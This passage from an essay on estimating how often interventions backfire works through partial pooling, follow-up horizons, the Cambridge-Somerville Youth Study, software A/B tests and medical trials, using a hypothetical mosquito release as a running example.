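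Two models could fit all the evidence equally well and still disagree about a large share of patients. Those patients then form a new reference class, and their outcomes show that at least one of the models is wrong.

It takes a lot of data, though. Roth and Tolbert estimate that the hospital would need roughly 34,000 cases for two fairly accurate models to agree within 5 points on 95% of patients. The crime prevention dataset has 574 studies. By the same formula, that would only bring two models to within about 15 points of each other, which doesn't help decide between 2% and 10%.

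Roth and Tolbert also say that the method cannot settle an individual prediction. If the foundation releases its mosquitoes and all goes well, that is what both the member who said 2% and the member who said 10% expected. Even a backfire would be only five times as likely on the second view as on the first. An insurer or a very large funder makes enough predictions to learn from its mistakes, but the board does not.

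### Partial pooling

When a case has a small class of its own, partial pooling combines the rate in that narrow class with the rate in a wider one, so there is no need to choose between them. The fewer cases the narrow class contains, the more weight the wider class's rate gets. Reichenbach's rule needs a cut-off between reliable and unreliable statistics, whereas partial pooling changes the weight gradually.

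Suppose that x of the n studies in the narrow class found harm, and that the wide class has a rate of R. The analyst treats the wide class as if it were m extra studies of the narrow one, with harm in a share R of them. The pooled estimate is

(x + mR) ÷ (n + m)

These imaginary studies are called the prior because they represent what the analyst believed before looking at the narrow class. For crime prevention, R is 3.8%, so a prior worth 50 studies consists of 1.9 harmful ones and 48.1 others. Five of the 32 boot camp studies found harm, so the pooled estimate for boot camps is (5 + 1.9) ÷ (32 + 50), or 8.4%. The table applies the same calculation to other types of programme that Welsh and Rocque counted, and also gives estimates for a prior worth 10 studies.

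| Type of programme | Harmful studies | Raw rate | Prior worth 10 studies | Prior worth 50 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 2 of 7 | 28.6% | 14.0% | 6.8% |
| Second responder | 2 of 10 | 20.0% | 11.9% | 6.5% |
| Boot camps | 5 of 32 | 15.6% | 12.8% | 8.4% |
| Drug courts | 5 of 154 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Employment programmes | 0 of 8 | 0% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Cognitive-behavioural therapy for offenders | 0 of 57 | 0% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

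The results are mostly sensible. The estimate for drug courts hardly changes, because there are many studies of them and their raw rate was already close to the average. Therapy and employment programmes both have a raw rate of zero, but therapy gets a lower estimate because 57 studies that found no harm are better evidence than eight.

The size of the prior matters a great deal for the small classes. Scared Straight looks about twice as risky with a prior worth 10 studies as with one worth 50. It looks riskier than boot camps with the smaller prior but less risky with the larger one. The two have the same estimated risk, about 12%, when the prior is worth 14 studies.

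The right size for the prior depends on how much the true rates differ between types of programme. The analyst should use only the wide class if every type has the same true rate, and only the narrow class if the types have nothing in common. With the average held at 3.8%, a prior worth about 15 to 20 studies best fits the results for all fifteen types. But those results are only about twice as likely with a prior worth 10 studies as with one worth 50, so a council could defend either column of the table.

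Pooling also assumes that the analyst has no other reason to think a particular type of intervention is unusual. The combined result of all seven Scared Straight trials is such a reason, and a council that relied on the 6.8% would be ignoring it. Where the original measurements are available, pooling effect sizes is better than pooling counts of studies that found significant harm.

### Choosing the larger class

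The calculation moved every type towards 3.8% because it used crime prevention programmes as the larger class. Scared Straight arguably belongs with boot camps instead, in a class of attempts to frighten or drill people out of crime. Seven of the 39 studies in that class (18%) found harm. Using it would raise the estimate for Scared Straight from 14% to 22% with a prior worth 10 studies, and from 6.8% to 19% with a prior worth 50, although 39 studies can hardly justify a prior that large.

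The objection may be right. An analyst could use the AIC to compare the two proposals, or pool the smaller group towards crime prevention as a whole and then pool Scared Straight towards the group. Both methods are reasonable, and they work because everybody agrees that Scared Straight and boot camps are crime prevention programmes and the same dataset covers them all.

The mosquito release has no such agreed larger class. Suppose again that there have been five releases of engineered insects and none has backfired. With a prior worth 10 cases, pooling gives these estimates:

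| Larger class | Its backfire rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria programmes | 2% | 1.3% |
| New biotechnologies | 5% | 3.3% |
| Releases of living things to control pests | 10% | 6.7% |
| Permanent changes | 40% | 26.7% |

Every estimate has fallen by a third, but the highest is still twenty times the lowest. The board could try to reconcile the four estimates by pulling them towards the backfire rate for a larger class that contains all four, such as interventions in general. But nobody has measured that rate, and the board would have to decide how much weight to give it.

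More releases would help. After 100 without a backfire, the same calculation would give 0.2% with malaria programmes as the larger class and 3.6% with permanent changes. The members would still disagree by a factor of twenty, but many of them might accept either risk. That assumes somebody had followed the releases long enough to know they hadn't backfired.

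## How the time horizon changes the rate

How long someone has to follow a release depends partly on their question. They might ask whether the release is doing harm at a given date, or whether it has done more harm than good by then. For some interventions, the two answers differ for decades.

### Total effect and effect at a date

Suppose a programme does 10 units of good a year for five years and 1 unit of harm every year after that. Its effect at a date is the good or harm it does in that year. Its total effect is the sum of its yearly effects so far. From year 5 onwards, the total at the end of year t is 55 − t.

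| Year | Effect in that year | Total effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +10 | +30 |
| 5 | +10 | +50 |
| 20 | −1 | +35 |
| 55 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | −45 |

Someone who measured the programme's current effect at any time from year 6 to year 54 would find harm, even though the programme had done more good than harm overall.

The backfire rate R(C, a, h, d) uses totals, since V(i, h) stands for how well things go over the whole period up to time h. Evaluators more often measure an effect at a single date, for example by asking people how much they drink now. Convictions and deaths are a partial exception because they accumulate. The number of convictions up to age 45 is a total, but it covers only one outcome.

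A funder might also give less weight to later years, which economists call discounting. At a discount rate of about 1.9% a year, the programme's endless small harms add up to as much as its early benefits, and at any higher rate the total never falls below zero. But people who think harm to later generations matters as much as harm today would reject such a discount.

### How often good early results turn bad

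In a whole class of interventions, the number of reversals depends on how closely late effects follow early ones. The usual measure is the correlation r, which is 1 if the early effects predict the late ones perfectly and 0 if they are no guide at all. Suppose that early and late effects are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that they are related in a straight line, and that both average zero. Then the chance that an effect that starts good ends bad is

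arccos(r) ÷ π

where arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. The chance is 14% at r = 0.9, 33% at r = 0.5 and 50% at r = 0.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof of this result, called Sheppard's formula. Two arrows from the same point represent the early and late effects, with an angle of arccos(r) between them. A line runs through that point in a random direction, and the effects have opposite signs if the line passes between the arrows. The line returns to its starting position after half a turn, or π radians, so the probability of opposite signs is the angle divided by π.

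An average effect of zero is a pessimistic assumption, because it means that half of all interventions do harm. If the average is positive, there is no such simple formula. The rate then depends on the Gaussian quadrant probability, which *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) defines as the chance that two correlated normal quantities both fall below given thresholds. The table shows how often a good early effect turns bad if the average effect is the same at both dates, with the average measured in standard deviations of the interventions' effects.

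| Correlation r | Average of zero | Average of half a standard deviation | Average of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 21% | 11% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 16% |

The bottom row also gives the share of all interventions in the class that do harm at the later date. This share doesn't depend on r, so a high correlation doesn't make late harm rarer, though it does make it easier to tell early on which interventions will cause it.

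An intervention's total effect switches between good and bad less often than its effect in a single year, because the later total includes the earlier one. Suppose that each year's effect averages zero and is independent of the others. If the effect in year 5 is good, the effect in year 20 has a 50% chance of being bad. But the totals up to year 5 and up to year 20 share five years, which gives them a correlation of √(5/20), or 0.5. If the total is good after 5 years, it has only a one in three chance of being bad after 20.

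Measurement error works in the other direction. If the true early and late effects have a correlation of 0.9, but half the variation in the measured early effects is noise from small samples, the correlation between the measured early effect and the true late effect is about 0.64. The chance that an intervention with a good early result has a harmful late effect then doubles, from 14% to 28%.

Almost nobody has measured r over decades. Doing so would require estimating the effects of dozens of similar interventions, each soon after it ended and again thirty years later. Researchers have only a few long studies, and each gives one early and one late estimate.

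### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The longest of these is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, the delinquency prevention programme that Joan McCord followed up. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor at Harvard, planned it in the 1930s after research on a Massachusetts reformatory found that 80% of its former inmates went back to crime. Cabot hoped a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble in the first place.

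*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Staff chose 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities, including similar numbers whom teachers rated "average" and "difficult". Psychologists sorted them into 325 pairs with similar health, intelligence, temperament and family background, and coin tosses decided which boys would join the programme. From 1939 to 1945, counsellors visited each treated boy about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They took the boys on trips, tutored them, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their parents. The control group got no special services. In 1942 wartime shortages led the staff to drop 72 pairs, leaving 253.

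Researchers have followed the boys up four times.

| Follow-up | Years after the programme | Ages | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3 | 14–22 | 96 treated boys and 92 controls had been to court, out of 325 each |
| 1956 | 11 | 22–30 | 107 treated men and 95 controls had convictions for serious crimes, out of 253 each |
| 1975–79 | 30 | 45–53 by the end | Treated men did worse on several outcomes |
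| 2016–18 | 72 | 84–92 by the end | No significant difference in mortality |

Neither difference in the first two rows was statistically significant. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) reports that the people who ran the first evaluation thought benefits would probably appear as the boys matured.

McCord's thirty-year follow-up found the opposite. About 42% of the treated men had undesirable outcomes, compared with 32% of the controls. With 253 men in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points. Among men with criminal records, the treated men were more likely to have committed at least two crimes (78% against 67%). The treated men who had died did so six years earlier on average than the controls who had died, and a smaller share of the treated men who answered a questionnaire had white-collar or professional jobs (29% against 43%).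 Yet two thirds of the treated men who answered said the programme had helped them.

The groups were nearly identical on many other measures. Equal numbers had a conviction, 9.5% of each group had died, and 8.3% of each had been in a mental hospital for something other than alcoholism. Gottfredson therefore describes the harms as "subtle". McCord compared so many outcomes that chance could have produced a significant difference or two, but chance less easily explains why the differences all favoured the controls.

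Flaws in the design might explain it. Gottfredson notes that the staff mostly tossed the coin for sets of eight or nine pairs at once, so there were far fewer than 325 independent tosses. More seriously, the staff dropped treated boys who seemed to be doing well, along with their matched controls. The staff didn't select the controls by their progress, so the treated boys who remained may have been worse off than their controls for reasons unrelated to the counselling. Small differences in the boys' backgrounds favoured the controls on 19 of 20 measures. The 1948 court figures avoid the selection problem because they cover all 325 pairs, but the later follow-ups don't.

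In a reanalysis of the results on crime, Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane also object that when McCord could not find one member of a pair, the other stayed in the comparison, which loses some of the protection that matching provides. This applies to the results McCord published in 1978, but according to Welsh and colleagues, McCord's 1981 analysis dropped the incomplete pairs and kept 241 complete ones.

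The flaws weaken the case that the programme did harm, but more likely than not it still did harm, or at least did no good. Thirty years of records show no sign of the benefit Cabot hoped for.

### When the harm began

The programme may have done harm all along that the study was too small to detect. In 1956, treated men were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a serious conviction, with a margin of error from about 4 points less likely to 13 points more likely. That range includes a harm as large as the one McCord reported later, so the figures don't show that the programme was harmless for eleven years and then became harmful. This also isn't a clear case of a reversal, because the early results never looked good.

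The proposed explanations for the harm differ on when it should have appeared. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* calls the deviancy training hypothesis, that the boys encouraged one another to break the law, perhaps the most important of them. McCord and colleagues found that boys who went to summer camp more than once were far more likely to do badly than their matched controls, while boys who went only once were not. However, counsellors chose who went to camp and may have sent the boys who were already in trouble. If the boys did encourage one another at camp, some of the damage should have appeared in court records by 1956. Another of McCord's ideas was that the attention raised the boys' hopes too high and left them disappointed with their jobs and marriages, a harm that could hardly appear until they had them. McCord found some support for both explanations.

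In the latest follow-up, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) traced 488 of the 506 men and found that 446 had died. They found no significant difference in mortality and concluded that the earlier harm to mortality did not persist.

That conclusion needs care, because longer follow-up can't explain the different findings on early deaths. McCord found more deaths before 35 among the treated men, while the later team found no significant difference in deaths before 40 (18 treated men and 14 controls). Every man still alive in 1976 was already at least 42, so all the deaths in both comparisons had happened before McCord's follow-up ended. The different results must come from the choice of age, the method of analysis or the records each team found.

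Comparing how many men had died by 2017 is also a poor test of lasting harm. Nearly everybody dies by 90, so the two groups' figures would be close even if the programme had taken ten years off each treated man's life. Comparing how long the men lived comes closer to measuring the total effect. On that measure, treated men died at a rate 18% higher than the controls, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 41% higher. The median age at death was 69 for treated men and 70 for controls. This is weak evidence of harm, but it is not evidence that the harm went away.

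McCord also studied outcomes other than mortality. Welsh and colleagues could not assess crime in old age in their 2019 paper and were still working on that assessment in 2022.

### Choosing a follow-up date

Anyone counting backfires has to give each study a single result, even if researchers measured outcomes several times. Welsh and Rocque used the latest result, so they did not count the short-lived harm in the Montréal programme for disruptive boys. The boys' mothers reported that harm three years after the programme ended, but reports from teachers and the boys showed none. Including the programme would have raised the number of backfires from 22 to 23 and the rate from 3.8% to 4.0%.

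Leaving it out was reasonable, given that two of the three measures disagreed with the mothers. But the rule itself is harder to defend as a way to count total effects. If the boys really did steal more for three years, their victims lost property regardless of what the boys did at thirty. The rule also misses temporary benefits. The Nurse-Family Partnership, in which nurses visit new mothers, reduced delinquency among boys at age 15, but a follow-up at 19 found no effect.

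Counting a programme as harmful if any follow-up finds harm would not be much better. A programme that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful at a single follow-up, but a nearly 10% chance of looking significantly harmful at least once in four independent follow-ups. The programmes that researchers study most would therefore look the most dangerous.

A third possibility is to fix a date in advance, such as ten years after the start, and use the result closest to it. This makes programmes easier to compare but discards information about the ones with longer records. The best method is to add up the effects over the whole period, with estimates for the years between follow-ups. Few studies report enough to do this, and the analyst would still have to decide how to weigh different harms against each other, such as thefts at fifteen and a heart attack at forty-five.

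Most crime programmes have only one follow-up, so there is no choice of time horizon, and that follow-up is too short to detect harm that begins in middle age. If researchers had stopped following the Cambridge-Somerville boys after 1956, they would have recorded the programme as having no effect.

### Longer horizons and older interventions

Lengthening the horizon also changes the class. Only interventions that began by 1996 could have thirty years of results at the end of 2026. A class that required that much follow-up could include beetles released to eat weeds but no gene drives. Of the 22 harmful crime programmes, 20 appeared in reports dated 1990 or later, so hardly any could have had a thirty-year follow-up when Welsh and Rocque counted them in 2014.

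Older interventions differ from new ones in ways that affect how often they do harm. The Cambridge-Somerville boys grew up in the Depression, 91% of them were white, and the study included no girls because people then assumed that only boys became criminals. Counselling for young people has since become more structured. The weed-control agents with the longest records also went through the least testing. If the backfire rate is 5% after five years and 15% after thirty, the difference could mean that harms take time to appear, or that older programmes were run worse. An analyst can separate these explanations by comparing the same old programmes at five and thirty years.

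Long follow-ups also depend on luck and persistence. McCord kept unusually careful records, and 78% of the men still lived in Massachusetts when she looked for them. Researchers may be keener to trace participants when they suspect a programme did harm or want to confirm its early success, so interventions with long records are probably not typical even of their own period.

Incomplete follow-up lowers the rate in a more mechanical way. Suppose that researchers followed 100 programmes for five years and found that four had backfired, two in each half of the list. They then stopped following the first 50 programmes but continued with the others for another 25 years, and found eight more backfires. The simple count is 12 in 100, or 12%. But the first 50 had no chance to show a late harm. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, takes this into account.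 After year 5, eight of the 48 remaining programmes backfired, which gives a thirty-year rate of

1 − (96/100) × (40/48) = 20%

This correction assumes that the programmes nobody followed would have done harm as often as the others. It also assumes that a backfire happens once and is permanent, like a death, whereas a programme's total effect can fall below zero and recover. The correction would still improve most published counts. New drugs, for example, can receive serious warnings many years after approval, so the recently approved ones in any list will look too safe.

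### Whether effects fade

Some people think short horizons are good enough because most effects fade, as in the research on historical persistence that Ben West cited. If the rate at which a programme does good halves every two years, five years of follow-up would capture 82% of all the good it will ever do, and the total would never change sign. Much of what nudge units do probably fits this description. For example, a clearer letter about a late bill has little effect once people have paid.

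Others answer that the intended effect may fade while a side effect lasts. If the same programme also does 1 unit of harm every year, its total effect turns negative after about 29 years. If it does only 0.1 units of harm a year, this takes about 290 years. That yearly harm is a hundredth of the initial benefit, and no ordinary trial could detect it.

Each side can be right about particular interventions. If benefits and side effects both fade at a steady rate, the total effect of each is its starting size multiplied by how long it lasts on average. A harmful side effect that starts a tenth as large as the benefit outweighs it only if it lasts more than ten times as long. People who rely on short follow-ups therefore need some reason to think that side effects fade about as fast as benefits, while people who worry about the distant future need some reason to think that side effects fade more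 slowly. The second group could add that we are unaware of some side effects, but those could be good as well as bad.

The null finding in old age from Cambridge-Somerville supports the first group less than it seems to, because a few years of friendly visits may have shortened some lives, and that loss is permanent. Farrington and Hawkins, whom Welsh and colleagues cite, suggest instead that the earlier harms were rather weak from the start. One study with a flawed comparison can't settle how long the effects of social programmes usually last.

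For the mosquito release, the biologists have to ask separately how large the side effect would be and how long it would last. If a mosquito that spreads malaria more efficiently moved into the valley, it could breed there indefinitely, so even a slight increase in malaria might eventually outweigh a large early drop in cases. If villagers could keep the new mosquito out by spraying and draining ponds, the harm might last only a few years. Over a decade, the foundation could learn more about this by tracking which mosquitoes live in the valley than by counting malaria cases, because the new mosquito might arrive well before it caused enough illness to measure.

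## How the size of the harm and the comparison change the rate

A backfire rate also depends on how large a harm must be to count as backfiring and on what the intervention is compared with. Chance affects the rate too, because analysts have only estimates of the true effects, and those estimates are partly noise. A hypothetical class of interventions shows how much these three factors can change the rate.

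### One class and six rates

Suppose the true effects in a large class of programmes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. If the outcome is pupils' test scores, the average programme would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

An effect of zero is one standard deviation below the mean of the bell curve, so 15.9% of these interventions truly do harm compared with doing nothing. If only harms larger than 0.1 count, the cut-off is −0.1, two standard deviations below the mean, and the rate drops to 2.3%.

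Now suppose that researchers test each intervention on 400 people, half of them in a control group. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is then about 0.1. This noise adds to the real differences between interventions, so the estimates are more spread out than the true effects. Their standard deviation is

√(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141

Zero is 0.71 of these wider standard deviations below the mean, so 24% of the estimates are negative. Of every 1,000 interventions, 240 look harmful, but only 108 are. The other 132 do some good, even though chance made their trial estimates negative.

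Most analysts would therefore count only significantly negative estimates, meaning those more than 1.96 standard errors below zero. Here the cutoff is −0.196, and 1.8% of estimates fall below it. Of those 18 estimates in every 1,000, about 15 come from interventions that are truly harmful. But the class contains 159 harmful interventions per 1,000, so this count misses nine out of ten of them.

With 40,000 people in each trial, the standard error would fall to 0.01 and 11.7% of the estimates would be significantly negative. The interventions would be exactly as harmful as before, but the trials could detect much smaller harms. With still larger trials, the figure would approach 15.9%. So when an analyst counts significant results, the size of the trials determines how large a harm must be to be counted.

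The choice of comparison affects the rate just as much. If the same money could buy an established programme worth 0.1, half of the interventions are worse than that programme. If the programme is worth 0.2, 84% of them are worse.

| What counts as a backfire | Share of the class |
|---|---|
| True effect below zero | 15.9% |
| True effect below −0.1 | 2.3% |
| Negative estimate, 400 people per trial | 24.0% |
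| Significantly negative estimate, 400 people per trial | 1.8% |
| Significantly negative estimate, 40,000 people per trial | 11.7% |
| True effect below that of an alternative worth 0.1 | 50.0% |

Knowing how effects are distributed across the class also helps an analyst judge a single result. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes the standard method, partial pooling of effect sizes. If a 400-person trial gives an estimate of −0.2, the trial and the class average of 0.1 deserve equal weight, because the noise in the trial is as large as the real spread of effects across the class. The best guess is then −0.05, and the chance that the intervention is harmful is 76%. According to the paper, the method assumes that all the interventions come from a single distribution, which often isn't true in practice.

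### Microsoft's software experiments

Software companies test product changes with A/B tests, in which some randomly chosen users see the old version and others see the new one. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that about a third of ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. *A/B Testing at Scale*, a later set of Microsoft slides by Dmitriev, specifies that the negative results were statistically significant. A third is far above the 3.8% for crime programmes or the 5.4% for nudges.

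Large samples are part of the explanation. A test on 5% of American users of the home page of MSN, Microsoft's web portal, could detect a 0.35% fall in clicks, which is too small a change for any study of a boot camp to detect. But a large sample can't make a good idea look significantly harmful, except by rare chance. If a third of the ideas had significantly negative results, roughly a third or more really did make the measure worse.

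The other likely reason is that designers had already tuned these products. Once they have made the obvious improvements, a new idea may be as likely to hurt as to help. If the average effect in the invented class were zero instead of 0.1, half of the interventions would do harm, and 42% would have significantly negative results in trials of 40,000 people. The results would split evenly into thirds if the standard error were a little under a quarter of the spread of true effects.

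Microsoft's search engine, Bing, can be used to test this explanation because it is highly tuned and its experiments are enormous. In *A/B Testing* (2018), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues analysed 1,466 Bing experments with an average of 19 million users each, and found that the average idea slightly worsened short-run measures of how well the search engine worked. Their later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), gives a distribution of true effects that roughly fits these data. It is centred on −0.0009%, and most effects are within a few thousandths of a per cent of that, but a few are very large.

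With that distribution, about 60% of ideas truly make Bing worse, but only about 4% of experiments would have a significantly negative result. This is because the standard error of a typical experiment is 0.0224%, several times larger than most of the effects. So tuning a product can increase the share of harmful ideas while making the harm much harder to detect.

The rate depends heavily on how large a harm must be to count. About 8% of ideas make Bing worse by more than 0.01%, and 0.4% make it worse by more than 0.1%. Microsoft staff valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes 0.01% worth a few million, so the company has good reason to care about harms that no user would notice.

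Judging by the Bing figures, Microsoft's original estimate that a third of experiments had negative results probably came mostly from products where changes could have larger effects, good or bad. For example, tailoring answers to a visitor's browser and operating system increased clicks on part of the support site by over 50%. The original estimate is also rough, because the team's platform had run only 54 experiments by then. Even if exactly 18 of them were negative, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%.

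Kohavi and colleagues acknowledged that teams may test mainly the ideas they are unsure about. They thought this bias was smaller than most people would expect, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and fewer than half succeeded. Some experiments degrade the product on purpose. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, a paper on Bing, defends these experiments for what the company learns from them. They don't belong in a count of backfires, because nobody expected the change itself to help.

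Success rates at other companies are lower still. Slides by Kohavi (2022) give 15% for Bing, 10% for Booking.com and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. The slides don't separate the ideas that did harm from those that made no detectable difference, so they don't show how many of the other 92% of Airbnb's ideas backfired.

The most recent evidence is *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026), which reports eight experiments on popular design tricks, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users. Two had significantly positive effects and one had a significantly negative effect. One negative result in eight is compatible with almost any true backfire rate up to about half. Even with samples this large, the team couldn't measure effects on revenue or completed purchases precisely enough, so they had to use clicks and items added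 to shopping carts. A button that attracted more clicks but lost sales would have counted as a success.

### New treatments and established treatments

Medicine provides the clearest example of a rate near one half. *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined four sets of publicly funded trials. Each set was a consecutive series of trials registered at or before their start, so those with disappointing results couldn't easily be left out. Two sets covered cancer, one neurological disorders, and one a mixture of diseases. Together they included 743 trials and 297,744 patients.

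Slightly under half of the new treatments did worse than the established ones. On average, the new treatments did a little better, with death rates about 5% lower.

This doesn't mean that nearly half of new treatments hurt people compared with no treatment. Imagine a disease from which 60% of patients recover untreated, 90% recover on the standard drug and 85% recover on a new one. The new drug backfires compared with the standard drug, but it helps many more patients recover than no treatment does. The comparison with the standard drug matters to patients who would otherwise have taken it, while the comparison with no treatment matters to a clinic that can't get the standard drug.

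The way researchers choose treatments for trials also pushes the rate towards one half. Assigning patients at random is ethical only if doctors are unsure which treatment is better, so a drug that everyone expects to be worse, or much better, shouldn't enter such a trial. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider their results consistent with this rule. Charities have no similar rule and usually run programmes they expect to work, so if their judgement is any good, fewer than half of those programmes should do worse than the alternative.

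In the medical trials, it made no significant difference to the results whether the new treatment was compared with an existing treatment or with a placebo or no therapy. This seems to conflict with the invented class, where switching the comparator from nothing to a decent alternative raised the rate from 16% to 50%. A likely explanation is that researchers use placebos mainly for diseases that have no good treatment, and these may be the diseases for which it is hardest to find one. If so, the placebo trials don't show how the new treatments tested for other diseases would have compared with no treatment.

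The 743 trials are less than 1% of all randomised trials, and none had a commercial sponsor. But within this group, the success rate of new treatments didn't change in half a century, even though the established treatments they were compared with kept improving.

### Recovering true effects from noisy trials

In the invented class, we knew the true effects and used them to work out the trial results. A real analyst has to estimate the true effects from the trial results. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, did this with 23,747 trials from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews in health care.

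They first divided each trial's estimate by its standard error to get its z-value. This puts trials of blood pressure and trials of survival on the same scale, and gives the noise in every z-value a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The variance of the z-values is the variance of the true effects plus that of the noise, so subtracting 1 leaves the variance of the true effects, measured in standard errors. Statisticians call this step deconvolution.

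A single bell curve didn't fit the data well, so van Zwet and colleagues used a mixture of four. One of them accounts for 30% of the trials, and its z-values have a standard deviation of 2.40. The true effects in that group therefore have a standard deviation of √(2.40² − 1) = 2.18 standard errors. The method shows how large the effects in the whole collection tend to be, but not what any particular treatment did.

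Most true effects are small compared with the noise. The median trial had a power of 13%, or a 13% chance of finding a significant result given the true size of the effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90% power, but they calculate it for the effect they hope to find. Van Zwet and colleagues think power is low mainly because many treatments have smaller effects than researchers hoped.

Trials with low power miss many backfires. A trial with 13% power detects a real harm only about one time in eight, so the 3.8% rate for crime programmes may be too low.

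When a trial with median power reaches significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. An analyst who counted only "serious" harms among the significant results would therefore include many that were mild. Low power also makes the overall count of harms too low.

The problem is smaller in some parts of medicine. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applied a similar method to late-stage placebo-controlled trials and found larger effects relative to the noise. Its figures imply a median power of about 45%.

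All this assumes that whether a trial is published doesn't depend on its results. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed almost the same set of Cochrane trials and found results consistent with some publication bias, but not much. That makes the assumption more plausible for medicine, but not for nudges, where journals were far more likely to publish significant results.

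### Why a sign error is not a backfire

*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 23,551 trials, estimates that 2% of significant results and 29% of the rest point in the wrong direction. These figures measure how often a trial's result and the true effect have opposite signs, not how often interventions backfire.

A sign error occurs when the estimated effect and the true effect are in opposite directions. If a trial correctly finds that a drug harms patients, the drug has backfired but there is no sign error. An unlucky trial can also suggest that a helpful drug is harmful, which is a sign error even though the drug has not backfired.

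In the invented class with 400 people per trial, 1.7% of the significant results have the wrong sign, while 15.9% of the interventions backfire. If every effect were reversed, so that the average intervention did 0.1 of harm, the share of significant results with the wrong sign would still be 1.7%, but the backfire rate would be 84.1%. The rate of sign errors therefore can't show whether most interventions in a class help or harm.

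The Cochrane analysis can't supply a backfire rate because van Zwet and colleagues ignored the direction of effects. The sign of a trial's result depends on which treatment the analyst subtracts from the other, and they considered that choice arbitrary. They assumed that the true effects are spread evenly on both sides of zero, so half would be negative whatever the treatments did. To estimate how often new treatments do harm, someone would have to go back through the trials and record which treatment was new.

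Even the 2% is open to dispute. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack showed in *Are 2% Sign-Errors in Clinical Trials a Statistical Crisis in Science?* that a very different model fits the same data equally well. In that model, 57% of the trials tested treatments with no effect, and about 10% of the significant results are false discoveries, meaning that the true effect is zero or in the opposite direction. Schimmack thinks the data can't settle which model is right, but he puts the share of false discoveries at 14% at most.

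The backfire rate could depend heavily on how many effects are assumed to be exactly zero. Suppose that half of all non-zero effects are harmful. If no effect is exactly zero, as van Zwet and colleagues assume, the backfire rate is 50%. If 57% are zero, it is about 22%. The two models differ mainly over whether a great many effects are tiny or absent, a distinction few patients would care about. Counting only harms large enough to matter would remove most of the disagreement, which is a good reason to set the threshold above zero.

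### Outcomes that conflict

So far each intervention has had a single effect, but real programmes affect many things at once. Suppose an intervention has five equally important outcomes, and its effect on each is an independent draw from the original bell curve with a mean of 0.1. It has a 58% chance of making at least one outcome worse, but only a 1.3% chance of having a negative average effect across all five, because losses on one outcome are usually smaller than the gains on the others. An analyst who counts any harm would report a rate more than forty times as high as one who counts net harm. Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which would narrow the gap.

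Ten of the 22 harmful results that Welsh and Rocque counted in crime prevention studies came from programmes with good or null results on other outcomes. If all ten did enough good in other ways to outweigh the extra crime, the backfire rate would fall from 3.8% to 2.1%. But nobody checked whether the 552 programmes without a harmful crime result did other kinds of harm. If 5% of them did enough other harm to outweigh any benefit, the rate would be 8.6%, counting all of the original 22.

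Sometimes it isn't clear whether an increase in the measured outcome is bad. In experiments on second responder visits after family violence, the police received more reports of abuse from visited households, but victims did not describe more violence when researchers asked them. The visits may have made victims more willing to call the police, which many people would consider a success.

To say whether a programme did net harm, an analyst needs to decide how much each outcome matters:

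net effect = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Each e is the effect on one outcome, and each w is the weight given to it. For example, a boot camp that increased reoffending by 5 percentage points and employment by 10 would do net harm if one more person reoffending is more than twice as bad as one more person finding a job is good. No trial, however large, can settle how to weigh those two outcomes.

Microsoft had to choose what weights to give revenue and lost clicks when it considered adding three advertisements to the MSN home page. The marketing team expected the advertisements to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day, but in a 12-day test they slightly reduced clicks and page views. Kohavi and colleagues priced a lost click in two ways, using the destination site's estimate of a visit's value and the amount Microsoft paid search engines for a similar visit. The two prices were close, and the lost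 clicks cost more than the advertisements would bring in, so Microsoft dropped the idea. Users who found the offers useful might have disagreed with the company's weights.

Analysts can sometimes classify a programme without agreeing on exact weights. If its net effect is negative under every set of weights a reasonable person might choose, it is a backfire, and if the net effect is always positive, it isn't. Analysts should report the remaining programmes separately as undetermined.

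The board could settle some of this for the mosquito release before it has any results. Suppose the release would prevent 1,000 deaths from malaria a year but reduce the number of bats that eat mosquitoes. Most people would probably call that a net benefit. If it prevented only two deaths and wiped out a species of bat found nowhere else, board members might agree on every fact about the release and still disagree about whether it had backfired.

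## Whether AI safety work fits any of these classes

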